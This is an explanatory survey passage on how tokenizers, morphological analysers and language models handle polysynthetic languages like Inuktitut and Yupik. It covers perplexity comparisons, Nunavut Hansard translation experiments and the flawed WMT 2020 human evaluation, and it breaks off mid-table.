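Morfessor is a program that looks for morphemes without any examples of correct divisions. It searches for the list of pieces that minimises the length of the list plus the length of the text spelled with those pieces. In the toy text, it can store "s" once and use it in "dogs", "dots" and "cats", instead of storing three plurals. Very short pieces would make the list even shorter, but then each word would take many pieces to spell. A later variant, FlatCat, distinguishes categories of pieces, such as stems and suffixes, and another, LMVR, limits the size of the list. All three only cut the written word, so "savi" and "savik" remain different pieces.

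A finite-state analyser can restore the dictionary forms. Linguists write down the roots, the affixes, the order in which they combine and the sound changes, such as "k disappears before -ggiq". Software turns this description into a network in which each link pairs a symbol of the written word with a symbol of the analysis. Following a path through the network converts *saviggirunnaqtutit* into *savik*, *-ggiq*, *-runnaq* and *-tutit*. In principle, the same network can also produce written words from analyses.

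Writing an analyser takes between two weeks and a year, according to Schwartz and colleagues, depending on the developer's experience and what exists for related languages. Uqailaut, the best-known analyser for Inuktitut, could handle about 70 percent of an earlier version of the Hansard. Elsner and Needle obtained a usable analysis for only 219 of 448 example words from an Inuktitut dictionary. Differences in spelling and dialect caused many of the failures. An analyser may also return several analyses without ranking them. Uqailaut gave six for *sikujuittuq*, "an area of the ocean where ice does not form".

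These gaps can cancel out the benefit. Schwartz and colleagues trained systems to translate Inuktitut into English. On BLEU, the word-matching score, the system using BPE reached 27.7 and the one using Uqailaut's morphemes reached 23.3. The researchers attribute the lower score to words that Uqailaut could not analyse, which stayed whole. Applying BPE on top of the morphemes raised the score to 26.6, slightly below BPE alone. They could not test translation into Inuktitut, because Uqailaut analyses words but does not produce them.

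That combination is one form of morphology-aware BPE. A segmenter or analyser marks the morpheme boundaries, and BPE then merges only within morphemes. In the toy text, a boundary in "cat-s" and "dot-s" would stop BPE from merging "t" and "s", so the plural would always be the token "s". *LGSE* (2026) lists several tokenizers of this kind, including MorphBPE and MorphPiece, that improved accuracy in various languages. *VerChol* (2026) goes further and builds the tokenizer from a grammar. For Tamil, an agglutinative language of southern India and Sri Lanka, this reduced the number of tokens per word from 3.52 to 1.86, so nearly twice as much text fits into the same number of tokens.

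A new tokenizer normally requires a new model, which few communities can afford to train. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) instead adds tokens to a model that has already been trained. When a frequent string is split into several tokens, the method looks for a single list of numbers that the model processes in nearly the same way as those tokens. The text then takes fewer tokens, but the model learns nothing new, so the method works only if the original training data included the language.

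### Reading characters or bytes

A model can also read single characters or bytes instead of using a list of pieces, as Google's CANINE and ByT5 do. "Savi" and "savik" then differ by one symbol, and the model can learn that "k" tends to disappear. But the sequences are longer. The knife-word becomes 18 steps in Latin letters, or 33 in syllabics, where a good tokenizer would need four. Longer sequences make training and use slower, as *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) notes. The byte premium also still applies, though some designs, such as MYTE, replace UTF-8 with an encoding that treats scripts more evenly.

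Newer designs take bytes as input but group them before the most computationally intensive part of the model. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net, which learns where to place the boundaries between groups as the rest of the model trains. If a boundary leads to worse predictions, training makes similar boundaries less likely. H-Net outperformed standard models with tokenizers. Further work includes *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026).

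Learned boundaries can come close to morphemes. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-Net++*, trained a model on Persian and compared the boundaries it learned with those linguists had marked. It scored 73.8 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and extra boundaries, although it was trained without morpheme labels. It also compressed Persian text 12 percent better than a model with BPE. But the training text had 1.4 billion tokens, thousands of times more than the St. Lawrence Island Yupik book collection contains. It is unclear whether a model can discover morphemes this way from a few hundred thousand words.

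### Does matching the morphemes help?

In *BPE vs. Morphological Segmentation*, Mager, Oncevay and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on four polysynthetic languages: Wixarika, Nahuatl and Raramuri in Mexico, and Shipibo-Konibo in Peru. They translated each language to and from Spanish, with between 7,400 and 14,200 training phrases per language. They varied only the method of splitting the polysynthetic language, keeping the translation model and the treatment of Spanish the same.

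Besides BPE, they tried Morfessor, FlatCat, LMVR and several supervised segmenters, each of which learned from about 500 to 700 words that people had already divided. The best supervised segmenters came much closer to the true morphemes than BPE did, with F1 scores of 84 to 90 compared with 53 to 71. The table shows translation quality in chrF, which compares characters, whereas BLEU compares words. An asterisk marks a significant difference from BPE.

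| Direction | BPE | Morfessor | FlatCat | LMVR | Best supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wixarika to Spanish | 30.5 | 29.2 | 31.4* | 31.0 | 26.8* |
| Nahuatl to Spanish | 37.6 | 35.3* | 37.0* | 36.8* | 34.6* |
| Raramuri to Spanish | 32.6 | 30.4* | 35.1* | 33.9* | 27.1* |
| Shipibo-Konibo to Spanish | 32.6 | 30.7* | 33.4 | 32.6 | 31.1* |
| Spanish to Wixarika | 31.2 | 29.6* | 35.1* | 33.8* | 28.5* |
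| Spanish to Nahuatl | 40.3 | 35.6* | 39.6* | 40.1 | 30.3* |
| Spanish to Raramuri | 29.6 | 26.7* | 29.5 | 33.8* | 24.1* |
| Spanish to Shipibo-Konibo | 36.5 | 33.2* | 37.6 | 39.0* | 25.2* |

Mager and colleagues conclude that unsupervised morphological segmentation beats BPE in five of the eight directions. That count takes the best of the three methods for each direction after seeing the results, but a developer has to choose beforehand. LMVR on its own still does well, winning significantly in four directions and losing in one. Plain Morfessor is significantly worse than BPE in seven.

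The supervised segmenters found the most morphemes but led to the worst translations in every direction. Mager and colleagues suspect that these segmenters had adapted too closely to their small, clean training sets. Some of them also generate the pieces letter by letter and can invent ones that don't exist, which the translation model then treats as unknown. Invented pieces can't fully explain the poor results, since one supervised method only marks where to cut and also did badly. The experiment tested segmentation learned from a few hundred examples, which is often the only option for languages of this size, and not segmentation into perfect morphemes.

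Other translation work on polysynthetic languages is similarly mixed. *Central Yup'ik and Machine Translation of Low-Resource Polysynthetic Languages* (Liu, Dominé and colleagues, 2020) reports its best results with Morfessor and a list of 30,000 pieces, but BPE did best with a smaller list. *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data* (2022) uses BPE for West Greenlandic, even though earlier work had found a method that matched the morphemes better.

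The choice of tokenization algorithm may matter more than whether the tokens match morphemes. Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, trained 72 small models on Telugu, an agglutinative language of India, and on Hindi and English. In Telugu, with lists of about 50,000 tokens, models with BPE averaged 65.8 over a range of tasks. Splitting the words with Morfessor first raised this to 67.3. Replacing BPE with Unigram, which starts from a long list of candidate pieces and removes the least useful ones, raised it to 77.3, and adding Morfessor to Unigram lowered it to 75.6. Closer alignment with morphemes was associated with somewhat better results on grammatical tasks. Unigram's lead may be exaggerated, though. BPE is usually successful but did no better here than single characters, so something in the set-up may have put it at a disadvantage.

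*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025), the broadest comparison, found almost no benefit from splitting words at morpheme boundaries. It measured how often the tokenizers of well-known models do this and compared the results with the models' scores on seven tasks. This alignment explained at most 2.4 percent of the variation in scores, and better alignment went with slightly lower scores. Part of the reason may be that a tokenizer that cuts words into tiny pieces hits most of the true boundaries by accident. Llama 2's tokenizer found the largest share of true boundaries of the five tested, which the researchers attribute to its excessive splitting.

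The test by Arnett and her co-authors also leaves out what makes Inuktitut difficult. They divided each word into a stem and at most one prefix and one suffix, so a tokenizer lost no points for misplacing the boundaries between a long word's suffixes. Poelman and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the test because those inner boundaries may matter even more. To get reliable answers, Arnett and her co-authors also kept only words whose stem stays unchanged when affixes are added, which excludes words like *saviggirunnaqtutit*, whose stem loses its last letter.

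## Are languages with complex words harder for a model to learn?

If a tokenizer hides a word's morphemes and most word forms are rare, the language should be harder for a model to learn. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether this happens and how much it matters. They mostly measure difficulty by perplexity, and some of their disagreement comes from computing it over different units.

### Perplexity depends on the unit

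Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and *N* is the number of units it contains. Suppose a text has two units, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Then *p* is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had picked each unit from four equally likely options.

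The units can be words, tokens or characters. Changing the unit changes *N* but not *p*, so one can convert one perplexity into another:

perplexity per word = (perplexity per character)^(characters per word)

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In the workshop report *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling*, a model that predicts the Bible one character at a time has a perplexity of 2.36 per character in Inuktitut and 2.51 in English. Inuktitut therefore looks slightly easier. Per word, the same two models have perplexities of 1,773 and 48, which makes Inuktitut look 37 times harder. The figures imply 8.71 characters per word in Inuktitut and 4.20 in English, and indeed 2.36^8.71 is about 1,770 and 2.51^4.20 is about 48. (The English words look so short because punctuation marks count as words.)

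The Inuktitut model also had more training text, 4.2 times the length of the Inuktitut New Testament, whereas the English model's was 1.9 times the length of the English one. When Schwartz and colleagues used only the New Testament, English was easier per character too, at 2.56 compared with 2.61 for Inuktitut.

Counting by words penalises a language that puts more into each word, and counting by characters favours one that uses more letters for the same content. It is fairer to compare the same content in each language and add up the model's surprisal (−log₂ *p*, in bits). The last column below estimates this for the whole New Testament by multiplying the number of words by the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity per word.

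| Language | Perplexity per character | Perplexity per word | Words in the New Testament | Bits compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.56 | 52 | 210,395 | 1.00 |
| Central Alaskan Yup'ik | 2.89 | 3,572 | 108,757 | 1.07 |
| Inuktitut | 2.61 | 4,231 | 110,977 | 1.11 |
| St. Lawrence Island Yupik | 2.64 | 2,689 | 121,549 | 1.15 |
| Spanish | 2.94 | 106 | 206,707 | 1.16 |
| Guaraní | 2.97 | 314 | 171,350 | 1.18 |

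Inuktitut has 81 times the per-word perplexity of English, but it needs only about 11 percent more bits to express the same content. Spanish, which is not polysynthetic, needs more bits than Inuktitut. These estimates are rough because the perplexities come only from the Gospel of John and the translations differ in wording, but errors from these sources could hardly explain the gap between 11 percent and a factor of 81.

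### Five ways to divide the Bible

Schwartz and colleagues tested which units suit polysynthetic languages best. They tested their models on the Gospel of John and used Luke to choose when to stop training. They trained either on the rest of the New Testament or on all the text they had, which included the Old Testament for some languages and stories for St. Lawrence Island Yupik. They left out the Nunavut Hansard because it would have given Inuktitut far more text than the other languages. The model was an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes one unit at a time and was standard before transformers. They took its settings from work on English because nobody had designed such a model for polysynthetic languages.

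They considered five units: whole words, characters, BPE tokens, Morfessor's pieces, and the morphemes found by a finite-state analyser. They dropped whole words because, in a language where most forms are rare, a model can score well by repeatedly predicting "unknown word", which is useless in practice. They had suitable analysers for only two of the languages. If an analyser produced several divisions of a word, they picked one by a simple rule, such as taking the shortest. If it produced none, they left the word whole in one version of the experiment and split it into characters or BPE tokens in the others.

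The table shows perplexity per character for the models trained on all available text. The training texts differ between languages, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Language | Characters | BPE, 500 tokens | BPE, 5,000 tokens | Morfessor | Analyser, then characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lawrence Island Yupik | 2.51 | 2.64 | 3.34 | 2.53 | 2.33 |
| Central Alaskan Yup'ik | 2.64 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 2.72 | – |
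| Inuktitut | 2.36 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.31 | – |
| Guaraní | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 2.93 | 2.69 |
| English | 2.51 | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.53 | – |
| Spanish | 2.69 | 2.72 | 2.60 | 8.97 | – |

BPE works best in English and Spanish but is never the best method in the polysynthetic languages. The analyser gives the best results in both languages that had one. In Yupik, the improvement from 2.51 to 2.33 means 8 percent fewer bits and cuts the perplexity per word from 1,790 to 980. In Guaraní, the analyser also gives about 8 percent fewer bits than Morfessor.

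An analyser helps only if it covers the vocabulary or another method can split the words it misses. With the New Testament alone, Guaraní had a perplexity of 4.82 when unanalysed words stayed whole, the worst result of any method. Splitting those words with BPE lowered it to 2.65, the best result. In Yupik, the analyser did slightly better without a fallback, at 2.30, but that score may overstate its performance because the model isn't penalised for predicting unknown words.

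Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the BPE and Morfessor settings. Morfessor's extreme result in Spanish, which they do not explain, suggests that a single training run can go badly wrong. The analyser's lead is still unlikely to be an accident, because it appears in two unrelated languages and with both amounts of text.

The choice of unit also changes the gap between languages. When the estimate for the New Testament uses characters, the polysynthetic languages need 7 to 18 percent more bits than English, and Spanish needs 16 percent more. When it uses 5,000 BPE tokens, the polysynthetic languages need 24 to 38 percent more, and Spanish needs 23 percent more.

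### Word structure or vocabulary size?

The first studies to compare many languages concluded that complex words make a language harder to model. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) used the proceedings of the European Parliament, which exist in 21 languages. It divided each model's total bits by the number of characters in the English version, so that a language's own spelling could not affect the result. For example, if the Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent *Putsch* are equally predictable, German gets the better score per character because it uses more letters. French needed 0.78 bits per French character, compared with 0.85 for English, so it looked easier than English, but it needed 0.92 bits per English character, which made it look harder.

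For each language, Cotterell and colleagues counted the categories that inflection marks, such as the third person singular of the present tense. English has 6 and Finnish has 198. Languages with more categories tended to need more bits, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for the LSTM (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). The researchers then replaced every word with its dictionary form and trained the models again. The correlation disappeared, and Finnish went from harder than English (1.05 bits compared with 0.85) to slightly easier (0.79 compared with 0.83).

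This is good evidence that the endings caused the difference, but not that models handle endings badly. Removing an ending also removes information, such as whether a noun is plural. Some of that information may be impossible to predict, in which case even a perfect model would need extra bits. Cotterell and colleagues left this question open.

*On the Relation between Linguistic Typology and (Limitations of) Multilingual Language Modeling* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 languages, using 40,000 Wikipedia sentences for each. It grouped the languages as isolating (another word for analytic), fusional, agglutinative or introflexive. Introflexive languages, such as Hebrew, change the vowels inside a root. A language's group predicted its perplexity. But the models predicted whole words, and perplexity per word is the measure on which Inuktitut looks 81 times harder than English.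 On that measure, a language with longer words would get a worse score even if the model predicted its sentences equally well.

The treatment of rare words has an even larger effect on such scores. Gerz and colleagues mention a Finnish model whose perplexity was about 20 when its vocabulary was limited to the 5,000 most frequent words and about 2,000 when it included every word. For this reason, they kept every word from the training text, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve the problem of which unit to measure perplexity over.

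Cotterell's group then tried to confirm its own finding on more languages and could not. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bibles in 62 languages to the parliamentary data, for 69 languages in all. Their statistical model separates the difficulty of a verse from the difficulty of a language:

bits for verse *i* in language *j* = *n*ᵢ × exp(*d*ⱼ) × noise

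Here *n*ᵢ is the amount of information in the verse, which is the same in every language, and *d*ⱼ is the difficulty of the language. With better-tuned models, the correlation between difficulty and inflectional categories in the parliamentary data fell to about 0.1 and was not significant. Mielke and colleagues suspect that a few outliers had produced the earlier result. Finnish, the most striking outlier, was much easier for the better-tuned models.

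Two simple counts predicted difficulty better in the Bibles: the length of the text in characters for models that predict characters, and the number of distinct word forms for models that use BPE. One proposed explanation is that a Bible is too short for a model to learn all the tokens in a large vocabulary.

Word structure could still be part of the cause under that explanation, because complex words are a major reason why a language has many distinct forms, as the counts for Yupik and Inuktitut show. In the parliamentary data, the number of forms and the number of inflectional categories correlated at about 0.69, and Mielke and colleagues concede that the original claim "may very well hold true after all". Their Bibles also barely covered the most polysynthetic languages. They included no Inuit or Yupik language, and the text labelled as Tecpatlán Totonac, from a Mexican family that linguists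 usually call polysynthetic, turned out to be in Telugu.

*Morphology Matters* (Park, Steimel and colleagues, 2020) identified that error. Several of the researchers had worked on the polysynthetic workshop. They trained models on 145 Bibles in 92 languages, including Greenlandic, Central Alaskan Yup'ik and two varieties of Inuktitut. Mielke and colleagues had tested only one of the 12 features of word structure in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database of grammatical features. Park and colleagues tested all 12 and consulted grammars to fill gaps in the database.

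Their results depend heavily on the unit. The table shows the rank correlation between bits per verse and two measures of vocabulary. It also shows the number of grammatical features significantly associated with difficulty.

| Unit | Number of distinct word forms | Type-token ratio | Significant features out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Morfessor | 0.50 | 0.44 | 4 |
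| BPE | 0.80 | 0.76 | 6 |

The models with BPE did best on languages with little inflection, for example those without case endings. But the number of categories a verb can carry, which Bickel and Nichols had surveyed, had no significant association with difficulty.

Park and colleagues' results don't seem to depend on how they set up BPE. They let the number of merges grow with the number of distinct word forms, so complex languages had more tokens to learn from the same text, but fixed numbers of merges gave nearly identical results. A more serious weakness is that 33 of the 92 languages are Indo-European, and the tests treat related languages as independent evidence. This makes the correlations look more certain than they are, but it doesn't explain why they nearly disappear when text in the same languages is split into characters.

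Park and colleagues also used finite-state analysers for seven languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Plains Cree, a polysynthetic language of Canada. In all seven, adding the analyser reduced the number of bits compared with using BPE or Morfessor alone. Morfessor beat BPE in 66 of the 92 languages, but plain characters beat Morfessor in all four Inuit and Yupik languages. A program that splits Turkish words into useful pieces may therefore still fail on Greenlandic.

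### Three explanations for the gap

Newer models are transformers and often train on far more text, so the gap might have closed. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2025) first checked whether it still existed. They used three sets of results to compare agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, with fusional languages, which they take to include English.

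| Results | What the analysis accounted for | Did fusional languages do better? |
|---|---|---|
| The 50-language study by Gerz and colleagues | Number of training tokens | Yes (*p* = 0.004) |
| Benchmark scores of multilingual models, including BLOOM and Llama 2 | Language family, model and task | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages | Model size, amount of data and language family | Yes (*p* = 0.02) |

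The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were equal. The benchmark scores are the most useful of the three because they measure correct answers, so they don't require choosing a unit for perplexity. In the other two, the unit is a word or a token from each language's own tokenizer.

Arnett and Bergen then tested three possible causes. The first was that tokenizers miss more morpheme boundaries in agglutinative languages. To measure this, they created MorphScore, a test later revised to cover 70 languages. The original version checks one boundary per word and gives a point if the tokenizer cuts there. It ignores other cuts and leaves out words that the tokenizer keeps whole. They applied it to 11 agglutinative and 11 fusional languages and expected the agglutinative ones to score lower, but the agglutinative languages averaged 66.3 percent and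 the fusional ones 53.3 percent. A language's MorphScore also did not predict its perplexity.

This rules out less than it seems to. In their reply, Poelman and colleagues point out that a tokenizer can cut "gathered" into eight single letters and still get a perfect MorphScore. It also gets a perfect score for dividing the Turkish word *arabaları* into *araba* and *ları*, although *ları* contains two suffixes. MorphScore therefore doesn't test the boundaries between suffixes, where the Finnish and Hungarian tokenizers did worst. When Poelman and colleagues checked every boundary in words of at least three morphemes, Finnish tokenization found 37 percent of the boundaries between stem and suffix but only 20 percent of those between suffixes. In Hungarian the figures were 71 and 44 percent.

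The second possible cause was inefficient tokenization. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5 percent more tokens for the same text, but the number of tokens did not predict perplexity. Their tokenizers also used the tokens in their vocabularies more evenly. Arnett and Bergen treat this evenness as a disadvantage, while the researchers who proposed measuring it treat it as an advantage. It explained about 3 percent of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10 percent for the type of language.

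The third possible cause was unequal amounts of training data. To test it, Arnett and Bergen used the *Goldfish* models, whose developers had adjusted the training data for each language's byte premium. Among 154 of these models' languages, mean perplexity was 143.62 for the agglutinative ones and 132.63 for the fusional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that no language is harder for a model because of its word structure, and that performance differs because the amount of data does. They note that this fits research on children, who learn to speak complex languages as well as simple ones.

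### Has the gap disappeared?

The agglutinative languages had 8 percent higher perplexity, a difference that was not statistically significant but may still be real. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in 13 repetitions, according to Poelman and colleagues. The result is weak evidence for a difference rather than evidence of equality.

The reported statistics are also inconsistent. Arnett and Bergen's 2024 preprint gives a *t*-value (the difference between the groups divided by its standard error) of 1.180, which would correspond to a *p*-value of about 0.24. The reported *p*-value of 0.077 requires a *t*-value of about 1.78. The *t*-value is more likely to be the misprint, because Poelman and colleagues, who were responding to the published paper, also use 0.077. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 23 points of perplexity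 if the *t*-value is 1.78, and from about −7 to 29 if it is 1.18. Both intervals include zero and a gap of 20 points.

Even if the gap did shrink, the byte premium may not be the reason. The Goldfish models differ from the earlier ones in their tokenizers, sizes and languages, and only three languages appear in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. As a cleaner experiment, Poelman and colleagues suggest training two models on each language with the same tokenizer and design, one on 10 megabytes of text and the other on 10 megabytes multiplied by the language's byte premium, and comparing them on the same test text.

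There is also reason to doubt that the adjustment could have such a large effect. It gives Georgian several times as much text, but Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish at most 6 percent more. The 1,989 small models that showed the gap had also trained on equal numbers of tokens, not bytes. Agglutinative languages needed only 3.5 percent more tokens for the same text, so the models for those languages had seen only slightly less content.

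In any case, we can infer little about polysynthetic languages from this conclusion. Arnett and Bergen describe polysynthesis as a tendency of agglutinative languages rather than treating polysynthetic languages as a separate group. None of the 22 languages in the original MorphScore is indigenous to the Americas. The Goldfish comparison averages across 85 agglutinative languages, so a large gap for a handful of polysynthetic ones would barely change the average.

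Poelman and colleagues go further and reject comparing perplexity between languages, even on translated text. Suppose a model gives the Spanish sentence for "Can you play chess" a perplexity of 20. An English model might give 18 to that translation but 22 to "Do you know how to play chess", which means the same. The translator's choice then determines which language looks easier. This is a real problem, and Mielke and colleagues' data suggest how large it is. Difficulty, measured in bits, varied with a standard deviation of about 8 percent across all 106 Bibles and about 5 percent among 11 translations into German. A difference of a few percent between two Bibles therefore doesn't show that one language is harder, and the 7 percent estimated for Central Alaskan Yup'ik is barely above that level. Correlations over dozens of languages are less affected, because the translators' choices partly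 cancel out.

As an alternative, Poelman and colleagues count how many different tokens occur next to a given token within words. In the parliamentary data, the average is 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. They suggest that agglutinative languages are harder to model because there are more options at each step, and more of them are about equally likely. The measure does not require a linguist to annotate the data, and it places languages on a scale instead of in two categories. Lithuanian, a fusional language, averages 6.3, almost the same as Estonian, which is agglutinative. But Poelman and colleagues have not yet checked whether the measure predicts how well models perform. Having more options at each step also does not necessarily mean more bits per sentence, because a language with complex words uses fewer words to say the same thing.

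The 2026 survey by Shani and colleagues takes a position between the two sides. It describes the effect of word structure as an "interaction effect", meaning that the same feature can do harm with one tokenizer or amount of data and almost none with another. The survey relies partly on Arnett and Bergen for its claim that the gap shrinks when the amount of data is equal, so that claim is subject to the same problems as their work. Its claim about tokenizers has firmer support. Park and colleagues kept the languages, texts and network design the same but changed the unit from BPE tokens to characters, which reduced the correlation between vocabulary size and difficulty from 0.80 to 0.19.

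Each model in that experiment was trained on less than one Bible's worth of text, and the workshop's models had little more. A model with BPE might learn Inuktitut's rare forms if its training text contained enough of them, and the Nunavut Hansard is the only collection large enough to test this.

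## What happens when a polysynthetic language has a large corpus?

Ordinary translation systems trained on over a million sentence pairs can produce parliamentary Inuktitut that fluent speakers rate about as highly as a human translation. The same systems do much worse than human translators on news. Complex words therefore don't stop a standard method from working, but the large corpus helps mainly with text similar to what it contains.

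### The Nunavut Hansard

The version of the Hansard corpus that Joanis and colleagues released covers 687 days of debate, from April 1999 to June 2017. One sentence has eight words in Inuktitut (*uqaqtii, gavamakkut aulajjaigiallattaarasummata uqausiq uummaqtitaukkannirasulluni ammalu ilinniaqtiit ilinniaqtitaulutik*) and 14 in English ("Mr. Speaker, this government is taking concrete action on language revitalization and student outcomes").

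The two sides don't always match this well. Until about 2005, transcribers wrote down the English speeches and the live English interpretation of the Inuktitut ones, and translators then put the English text into Inuktitut. Since then, each version has been a transcript of either the speech itself or its live interpretation. Interpreters sometimes shorten what they hear.

To turn the transcripts into training data, a program has to work out which sentences correspond. Joanis and colleagues hired two first-language speakers to pair about 12,000 sentences by hand, then compared automatic methods with these pairings. A program that matched whole words had an error rate of 10.2 percent. Splitting the words with BPE first lowered this to 6.6 percent, slightly better than the 6.9 percent with a morphological analyser.

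### How BLEU and chrF score a wrong ending

BLEU compares a system's output with a reference translation by a person. It counts matching sequences of one, two, three and four words:

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The factor *b* is a penalty for output shorter than the reference, and equals 1 otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

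chrF does something similar with sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces:

chrF = 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the output's character sequences that occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. Both are averages over the six lengths. The formula gives *R* more weight, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something.

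Suppose a system reproduces the Inuktitut sentence above perfectly, except that it writes *ilinniaqti* ("student") instead of *ilinniaqtiit* ("students"). Another system makes a similar slip in English and writes "students outcomes". Leaving out punctuation, the scores are:

| | Inuktitut | English |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 7 of 8 | 13 of 14 |
| Two-word sequences | 5 of 7 | 11 of 13 |
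| Three-word sequences | 4 of 6 | 10 of 12 |
| Four-word sequences | 3 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| BLEU | 71 | 86 |
| chrF | 97 | 97 |

The wrong ending lowers BLEU by 29 points in Inuktitut and 14 in English, because the Inuktitut sentence has fewer words and one wrong word affects a larger share of the word sequences BLEU compares. The two errors lower chrF by the same amount. BLEU would also stay at 71 if the system had written "walrus" instead of "student", whereas chrF would drop much further. But a translation that means the opposite can still score well on chrF, because leaving out a short suffix for "not" changes only a few letters.

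BLEU and chrF also give different results in practice. In *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling*, translation systems trained on the Hansard scored 27.7 BLEU into English and 17.8 into Inuktitut, but 47.1 and 46.7 on chrF. Schwartz and colleagues warn that scores for different directions are not comparable, so we can't conclude from BLEU that Inuktitut is much harder to produce than English, or from chrF that it is about equally hard. The reference translations are in different languages, and the chance of an accidental match differs between them. For example, Inuktitut has only three vowels, which probably makes short character sequences match by accident more often.

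Counting tokens instead of words doesn't solve the problem. When Schwartz and colleagues switched to tokens, the gap in BLEU grew from about 10 points to 16, but the gap in YiSi-0, a metric that gives words partial credit for shared strings of letters, shrank from 15 points to 8.

### More text or newer text?

The scores are easier to interpret within one translation direction and one test set. Joanis and colleagues trained the same neural system on different parts of the Hansard and tested it on three days of debate from June 2017. They sized the smaller parts to match two earlier releases, about a fifth and a third of the full corpus. The table shows the BLEU scores.

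| Training text | Into English | Into Inuktitut |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest fifth | 18.6 | 8.7 |
| Oldest third | 21.6 | 9.6 |
| Newest fifth | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Newest third | 31.8 | 19.8 |
| Everything | 35.0 | 20.3 |

More text improved translation between Inuktitut and English in both directions, but the age of the text mattered more. Using the newest fifth of the corpus instead of the oldest added over 10 points in each direction. Using the whole corpus instead of the newest fifth added 5.9 points into English and only 1.2 into Inuktitut.

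That last figure probably understates the benefit of the larger corpus. The same increase in data raised the Inuktitut YiSi-0 score from 48.2 to 51.8, so it seems to have helped the system get more parts of words right, but not many more whole words. The added text was also older than the newest fifth, so it was less like the test data.

*NRC Systems for the 2020 Inuktitut–English News Translation Task* (Knowles, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) suggests that newer text helps because the assembly's topics and the names mentioned there change over time, and because transcription and translation practices may have changed. The oldest fifth of the text dates from the years when translators produced the Inuktitut from the English transcript, which fits the last explanation.

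Whether the neural system did better also depended on the text. For translation into Inuktitut, an older statistical method, which assembles translations from phrases in its training data, outscored the neural system on both old samples (11.3 to 8.7 and 11.9 to 9.6) but scored lower on both new ones.

How words were split mattered less than the problems with tokenizers might suggest. Joanis and colleagues got their best results translating into Inuktitut with 2,000 BPE merges, but anything from 500 to 10,000 did nearly as well. Systems translating into English scored 35.0 whether they read Inuktitut in syllabics or in Latin letters. Schwartz and colleagues, whose BPE system had beaten the ones using an analyser, concluded that current methods seem adequate for Inuktitut, though they did not consider the question settled.

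Neither study trained the same system on as much parliamentary text in a language with simple words, so it is unclear how much the complex words still hurt translation. The workshop's other results show only how much worse translation gets with little data. Its Yupik systems, trained on 5,838 and 30,724 pairs of Bible verses, scored 4.4 and 5.3 BLEU when translating from English, though adding Inuktitut data helped a little.

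### What fluent speakers thought

An automatic score can't show whether a translation is good enough to use. In 2020, the yearly translation contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) included a task from English into Inuktitut, and teams entered twelve systems. The test combined 1,566 lines of the Hansard with 1,405 lines from Nunatsiaq News, a newspaper in Nunavut.

Fluent language experts from the Pirurvik Centre, an Inuit language organisation, rated the translations from 0 to 100. They saw each English sentence with its translation and the surrounding text. But Knowles and Lo (2022) found in *Test Set Sampling Affects System Rankings* that the organisers had made serious mistakes in setting up the task.

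- Nobody rated the Hansard translations. The organisers' software handed out documents of at most 70 lines, and the organisers had entered the Hansard as a single document. The published ranking therefore covered only news.
- One team had submitted the English text unchanged. The Pirurvik raters correctly gave it almost nothing but zeros, which distorted the adjusted scores of the other systems.
- One batch of ratings included human translations and another did not, although the organisers apparently adjusted both in the same way.
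- Stray quotation marks surrounded 844 of the news lines in English, Inuktitut or both. For the Inuktitut side, Knowles and Lo calculated that removing the marks from an otherwise perfect translation would cost over five points of BLEU across the news test.

The adjustment is meant to correct for strict and lenient raters. It converts each rating *x* into

*z* = (*x* − *m*) ÷ *s*,

where *m* is the average of a set of ratings and *s* is their standard deviation. WMT normally calculates *m* and *s* for each rating session. This works if every session contains a similar mix of good and bad translations. The Inuktitut news documents were long, so a session covered few of them and often left out some of the systems. A good system could then get a low *z* because its session happened to include the human translations, and a high one if its session included the untranslated English.

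Knowles and Lo had Pirurvik experts rate the Hansard translations too, in short sections and with the systems spread more evenly among the raters. For news, they recalculated *m* and *s* for each rater from the ratings of one system that all the raters had seen. The table shows the average unadjusted ratings of the human translation and eight of the systems.

| Translation | Hansard | News |
|---|---|---|
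| SRPOL (Samsung, Poland) | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| NRC (National Research Council of Canada) | 88.8 | 71.6 |
| NICT and Kyoto | 88.6 | 77.7 |
| Human | 88.1 | 90.3 |
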